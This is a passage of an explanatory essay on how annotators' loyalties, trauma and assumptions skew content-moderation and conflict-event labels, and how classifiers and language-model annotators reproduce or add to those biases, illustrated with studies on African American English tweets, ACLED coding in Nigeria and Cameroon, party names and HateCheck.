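Fear can also distort labels, including those of people with no loyalty to either side. Several moderators in the Kenyan lawsuit said the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, had threatened them for removing its videos. One received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses, and said he was now afraid to visit his family in Ethiopia. According to court documents, Sama first accused the moderators of inventing the threats, but later agreed to an investigation and moved one moderator to a safe house. Sama told Reuters it couldn't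 comment on the allegations, and neither Meta nor the rebels replied.

Claims Journal doesn't report that anyone changed a decision because of the threats. But threats could plausibly change decisions, which would favour whichever side is better at finding moderators' families. Moderators from other countries would be much harder to intimidate this way. An employer could reduce the risk by hiding moderators' names and sending the most dangerous cases abroad, with notes from somebody who knows the conflict.

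The work also harms the people who do it. Wabe said that dozens of his former colleagues had post-traumatic stress disorder and that he had thought about suicide himself. He earned less than two dollars an hour and felt he couldn't leave, because he had been imprisoned and tortured in Ethiopia. Muthoni describes a further case in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, in which one former moderator accuses Meta and Sama of abuse and intimidation. A former moderator writes in Tech Policy Press' *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies From Exploiting African Labor* that Meta ignored a judge's order to provide psychological care. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the dispute was still going on in November 2026.

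These accounts are a strong reason to give moderators breaks, treatment and the right to refuse material from their home region, but they are weak evidence about the quality of moderators' labels. Trauma might make a moderator remove anything that resembles what she has seen, or leave her so numb that she misses content she should remove. It might also drive out the people who know most about a conflict, because they are the most likely to recognise a face.

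Among these studies, only the one by Munir and colleagues had a comparison group large enough for a statistical test, and its annotators judged invented posts in two countries at peace. A useful experiment on war would start with killings whose perpetrators were later identified through a trial or confession. Coders from each side and from abroad would code these killings from the original news reports, using the same codebook, and the researchers would count their mistakes separately for each army. If the local coders made fewer mistakes than the foreign coders about both armies, projects would have good reason to hire them whatever their sympathies. If they did better only on killings by the enemy, a project would need coders from both sides or a way to hide which army was which.

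## What one-sided labels do to classifiers, and whether language models are more neutral

If a coder is slow to blame her own side, a classifier trained on her labels can repeat that bias on millions of reports or posts she never sees, and the usual tests may not reveal it.

### How a classifier exaggerates a skew

In the earlier imaginary dataset of 1,000 posts, liberals and conservatives disagree only about 50 veiled remarks about Black people. Panels of five conservatives called about 16 of these hateful, and panels of five liberals about 42. If a classifier trained on the conservatives' labels can't tell the 16 from the other 34 because they all use similar words, it will make the fewest mistakes by calling all 50 harmless. Its output then won't reflect the view of the 40 per cent of conservatives who found each remark hateful.

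A classifier trained on the liberals' labels will make the fewest mistakes by flagging all 50 remarks. The other classifier will flag none of them, so the two disagree about every remark even though the two groups of annotators differed by 30 percentage points.

Developers normally test a classifier on posts labelled by the same pool of annotators who labelled its training data. If the classifier trained on conservatives' labels is right about everything except the veiled remarks, it will match about 984 of 1,000 test labels, or about 958 if liberals labelled the test set. Both scores look excellent, so a developer would notice the problem only by scoring the veiled remarks separately, and would need to suspect those remarks already to do so.

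Testing against majority labels also hides ordinary disagreement among annotators. Suppose on average 30 per cent of annotators dissent from the majority label. A classifier that always matches the majority scores 100 per cent on the test set, but it agrees with a randomly chosen annotator only 70 per cent of the time. No classifier that gives one label per post could do better, but a developer who sees only the perfect score won't know that the annotators were so divided.

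The dissent may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose that four fifths of the annotators belong to a group that agrees with the majority label 80 per cent of the time, and the other fifth belong to a group that agrees only 30 per cent of the time:

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent

People in the smaller group would find this classifier wrong more often than right, and it would still have a perfect score.

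### Tweets in African American English

The best-known real case concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used datasets of tweets. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect, and compared this estimate with the label crowd workers had given the tweet. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in the other. In the first dataset, its correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative.

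The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first one had these results on test tweets:

| Dialect | Accuracy | Share of tweets not labelled "offensive" that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier had higher accuracy on African American English because nearly all of those tweets were already labelled "offensive" (at least 87 per cent, judging from the two figures in the first row), so the higher accuracy doesn't show that it worked better on the dialect. The annotators may not be entirely to blame for the number of offensive labels. The search for tweets started with terms from a hate speech database, which probably brought in the dialect's most abrasive tweets.

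The two classifiers also gave higher toxicity scores to African American English in a separate collection of tweets. This is evidence of bias if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues assumed but did not test. The gap was smaller when they grouped tweets by users' self-reported race. The first classifier gave tweets by Black users an average 20 per cent probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5 per cent for tweets by white users.

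An experiment gives more direct evidence. Researchers had workers judge 1,351 tweets and told some of the workers to consider the writer's likely race. Without that prompt, workers said that a tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of their judgements on tweets in African American English, compared with 30.1 per cent with it. The prompt may have helped workers, three quarters of whom were white, recognise friendly slang, though the researchers acknowledge that workers may also just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Either way, the tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what annotators had in mind about the writer.

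Later researchers found that the problem was common. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all flagged African American English more often than standard American English. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) identifies two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of them strongly associated with the dialect. Some of the apparent effect of dialect may therefore come from what the tweets are about.

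Similar errors affect other groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Developers can reduce the bias without collecting new labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to detect toxic language while a competing objective discourages it from relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English with little loss in measured performance. If the test labels share the annotators' bias, part of that loss may not reflect worse classification, because a classifier that corrected the bias completely would be marked wrong on every tweet the annotators had misjudged.

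### Battles and attacks on civilians in West Africa

Conflict datasets can pass on their coders' decisions in the same way. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave language models ACLED's descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked for the type of each event. Four were small general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers also fine-tuned two models, training them further on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

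The general-purpose models tended to recode battles as attacks on civilians. For Cameroon, their mistakes between these two categories were:

| Model | Battles coded as attacks on civilians (of 339) | Attacks on civilians coded as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62 (18.29%) | 0 |
| Llama | 35 (10.32%) | 0 |
| Mistral | 16 (4.72%) | 6 (1.66%) |
| Olmo | 14 (4.13%) | 6 (1.66%) |
| AfroConfliBERT (fine-tuned) | 2 (0.59%) | 1 (0.28%) |
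| AfroConfliLLAMA (fine-tuned) | 1 (0.29%) | 3 (0.83%) |

Muki and Owolabi call the first kind of mistake "false illegitimation" because they treat battles as legitimate violence. That reading of ACLED's label is questionable, since an armed clash can be a battle whether or not either side had a right to fight. A simpler description is that Gemma overcounted attacks on civilians.

Showing the models worked examples did not reliably help. Gemma recoded 22 battles as attacks on civilians with three examples and 34 with five. Olmo recoded 14 with no examples, 11 with three and 38 with five.

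Fine-tuning removed most of this error, but the fine-tuned models still labelled events differently depending on whether the actor was the state. In Nigeria, they were about 31 percentage points less likely to use the label "violence against civilians" when it was. Most of this gap must already have been in ACLED's labels, although Muki and Owolabi present it as bias in the models. AfroConfliLLAMA matched ACLED's labels on about 97 per cent of 1,000 Nigerian events, so it made about 30 mistakes. If half the events involved the state, as the researchers intended, those mistakes could account for only 6 points of its 31.7-point gap, even if all were in the same direction.

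The remaining 26 points or so could accurately reflect who attacked civilians, since an army may fight more battles than the groups it is fighting. They could also come from newspapers that avoid blaming soldiers, or from ACLED's rules. The models' output isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Comparing error rates is fairer, because it takes ACLED's labels as given and measures whether a model departs from them more for one side. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA caught 6.6 percentage points fewer of the state's attacks on civilians than of other groups' attacks. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT was 8.4 points more likely to mislabel an action as an attack on civilians when the state carried it out. So the fine-tuned models had biases of their own, though smaller ones, and not always in the state's favour. Mistral had the largest gap among the general-purpose models, catching 22.5 points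 fewer of the state's attacks in Nigeria.

Even these error rates measure disagreement with ACLED, whose definitions other conflict researchers dispute. If a model labels the imprecise shelling of a town as fighting between armies, that counts as an error, even though the label may follow another dataset's rule. The same model could look biased when scored against one dataset and accurate when scored against another. To show that the model was actually wrong, a researcher would need independent evidence of what happened and would have to defend a definition of an attack on civilians.

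The models also classify ACLED's own descriptions rather than the original news reports. A coder who thinks an event was a battle will probably describe it as one, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how ACLED's coders write as well as how they classify. In 8 of 20 events that Muki and Owolabi examined closely, a punctuation mark influenced AfroConfliBERT more than any other part of the text.

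The researchers also added loaded phrases to descriptions. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed the label in 21.1 per cent of cases, compared with 4.4 per cent for neutral edits. In Cameroon, a phrase accusing an actor of violating human rights changed the label in 66.7 per cent of cases, but that was four cases out of six. Some label changes are defensible. Replacing a neutral verb with "executed" suggests that the victim was a captive, which a careful human coder would want to know.

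All these models have at most a few billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so Gemma's 18 per cent is weak evidence of how those would behave. The inherited gap is more likely to persist, because a stronger model trained on the same labels should reproduce them even more closely.

### Language models and party names

A language model can also label posts from written instructions alone, without training on a project's own labels. It has no relatives in the war and doesn't get tired, but these advantages don't guarantee neutrality. There is strong evidence that it is accurate on some tasks. According to Muki and Owolabi, GPT-4 outperformed experts at political identification, which is consistent with the title of *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025). But researchers can check a politician's party against a record,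 and no such record exists for whether a post is hateful.

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's experiment with language models instead of human coders. Two versions each of ChatGPT and Llama classified the same 200 Austrian statements about immigration, with each of four party names and with no party name. In the preprint, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the radical right Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The human coders had reacted in the same directions, which settles the conflicting accounts of how the radical right's name affected them.

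Unlike the human coders, the language models also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. It is less certain whether party names influenced the models more strongly than the humans overall. In the analysis closest to the original study, the Greens' name had an effect of 46 points on the models and 22 on the humans, but the 13.9-point estimate comes from a more conservative analysis of the same labels.

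The experiment also shows that a model can be consistent without being neutral. The researchers ran every model ten times. Llama's labels were almost identical each time, with an alpha close to 1, yet party names still influenced them. Agreement between different models averaged only about 0.61. A team that ran one model repeatedly would see excellent reliability, but could get different labels from another model.

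One remedy is to hide the party, as with human coders. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, a press release about a 2025 experiment on source names, suggests asking the model twice, with and without the source, to see whether its answer changes. This test works better on models than on people, who might remember their first answer.

### The same sentence about seven groups

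In September 2026 Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models on HateCheck, a set of English test sentences. They used 421 sentence templates that differ only in the group they mention: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. On the full benchmark, every model had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. (This measure averages a model's accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences.)

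Two of the models nevertheless missed hateful statements about women unusually often. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups in the same sentences, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful statements about women, so current models do not all share this flaw equally.

The models also explained their labels. Hy4 did not label "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, but it did when another group replaced women. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation treated the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while its explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. "Women like you" could reasonably be read as an insult to one person, but the same reading should then apply to "Muslims like you".

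Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, and it made one model worse at recognising attacks on immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention.

All four models also made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These shared errors were mostly about abuse of individuals, where the models used a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark's. Letting several models vote may therefore not remove such errors. Wang and colleagues found that the best combinations of language models agreed more about election posts (an average alpha of 0.70) than the best sets of human annotators did (0.62). The models could have applied the codebook better, or they could have learned similar patterns from similar text.

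Models can also disagree badly. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label 500 tweets, of which 43 per cent were hateful according to the dataset. Mistral labelled 75.2 per cent hateful and Qwen 70.6 per cent. Zephyr's total was exactly 43 per cent, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 per cent of the others:

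0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43

All three models labelled strong opinions in tweets about abortion as more moderate than they were. In the dataset, 67.5 per cent of the tweets were labelled as opposing abortion, but the models gave that label to 27.9 or 43.9 per cent and overused the label for no stance. A model can therefore misrepresent a debate by choosing the label that looks neutral. The three models are small and dated, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

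Prompt wording also affects the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that rewriting the same moderation policy in a different style changed accuracy on hate by about five percentage points, even for the most capable models it tested. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences a model's labels much as whoever writes a codebook influences those of human annotators.

### German comments about immigration

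The strongest recent evidence for replacing human annotators comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026). They looked for hostility towards immigrants in comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties. Crowd workers and language models answered the same two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively.

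The researchers then trained classifiers on the answers. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled about 25,000 for $28. The classifier built on one of the four language models had an average F1 of 0.77 when trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 0.73 when trained on human labels. GPT-5.2's labels also gave better results with two of the other three models.

The machine's labels predicted human judgements better than human labels did, partly because there were more of them. But GPT-5.2's labels did about as well or better even with the same 3,800 comments. Another likely reason is that only one worker labelled each training comment, while most test comments had the majority label of three workers. A model that applies one standard throughout can be easier to learn from than six people with different standards.

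This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 can stand in for these workers, but it doesn't show that the labels are neutral. The six workers were mostly white, all lived in Germany, and hadn't been screened for their politics. The second question also counted "deportation rhetoric" and blaming immigrants for social or economic problems as negative portrayals. Some voters would call that a fair description of hostility, while others would say it treats an argument about policy as an offence. Even a model that applied the question perfectly would produce labels that reflect the first group's view.

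The models also labelled comments about border control "anti-immigrant" far more often than the human annotators did. GPT-5.2 used the label 49 percentage points more often, and the gap was between 45 and 63 points for every combination of model and instructions. Someone who wanted stricter border checks but was not hostile to immigrants would therefore be at particular risk of being falsely labelled anti-immigrant. The effect on overall scores was negligible, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

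Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, between 2 and 14 per cent of a classifier's errors were made with over 90 per cent confidence. With GPT-5.2's labels, the range was 11 to 30 per cent. If a platform sends only uncertain cases to human moderators, they will see a smaller share of these classifiers' errors.

### What a label does to a post

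Whether a post is "offensive" or "hateful" can decide whether a platform removes it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy, which covered attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Abuse of anyone else counted as offensive but was allowed.

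Under that policy, the tweet about Democrats terrorising old folks would count as offensive at most. Leonardelli and colleagues' labels don't separate offence from hate, so a platform that used a classifier trained on them might remove the tweet because of a 3–2 vote on a different question.

Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. That figure depends on the labels, and annotators agreed only moderately on them (a kappa of 0.50). If they had wrongly called many permitted tweets hateful, Twitter would look more negligent than it was. But tweets that annotators flagged more confidently were no more likely to disappear, and neither were violent ones. Twitter removed scams and adult content far more often. So the conclusion that it enforced its hate speech policy poorly doesn't seem to depend on borderline labels.

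Automatic removal would depend on them much more, because only 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of hateful tweets and clears 98 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 tweets, it would flag 261 of the 290 hateful ones and about 1,994 harmless ones, so 88 per cent of the removals would be mistakes. If annotators' labels had trained it to flag one dialect or one opinion about borders more often, many of the wrongly removed tweets would come from people who use that dialect or hold that opinion.

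No classifier that Tonneau and colleagues tested found most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Of the 0.5 per cent of tweets that the best conventional classifiers scored as most hateful, 38 per cent were offensive but not hateful.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend that human moderators review the highest-scoring tweets and decide what to do with them. They estimate that preventing 80 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue, even with three moderators checking each tweet.

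This gives the final decision back to people, but the classifier still determines which tweets they see. If it gives low scores to insults against women, moderators who would have recognised those insults won't see them. A platform could look for such gaps by having moderators read a random sample of low-scoring tweets. At the rates above, 10,000 of these tweets would take one moderator 100 hours to read and contain only about 15 hateful ones, too few to compare one group with another. It would be much quicker to give the classifier the same sentence about each group, as Wang and Song did, and compare the scores.
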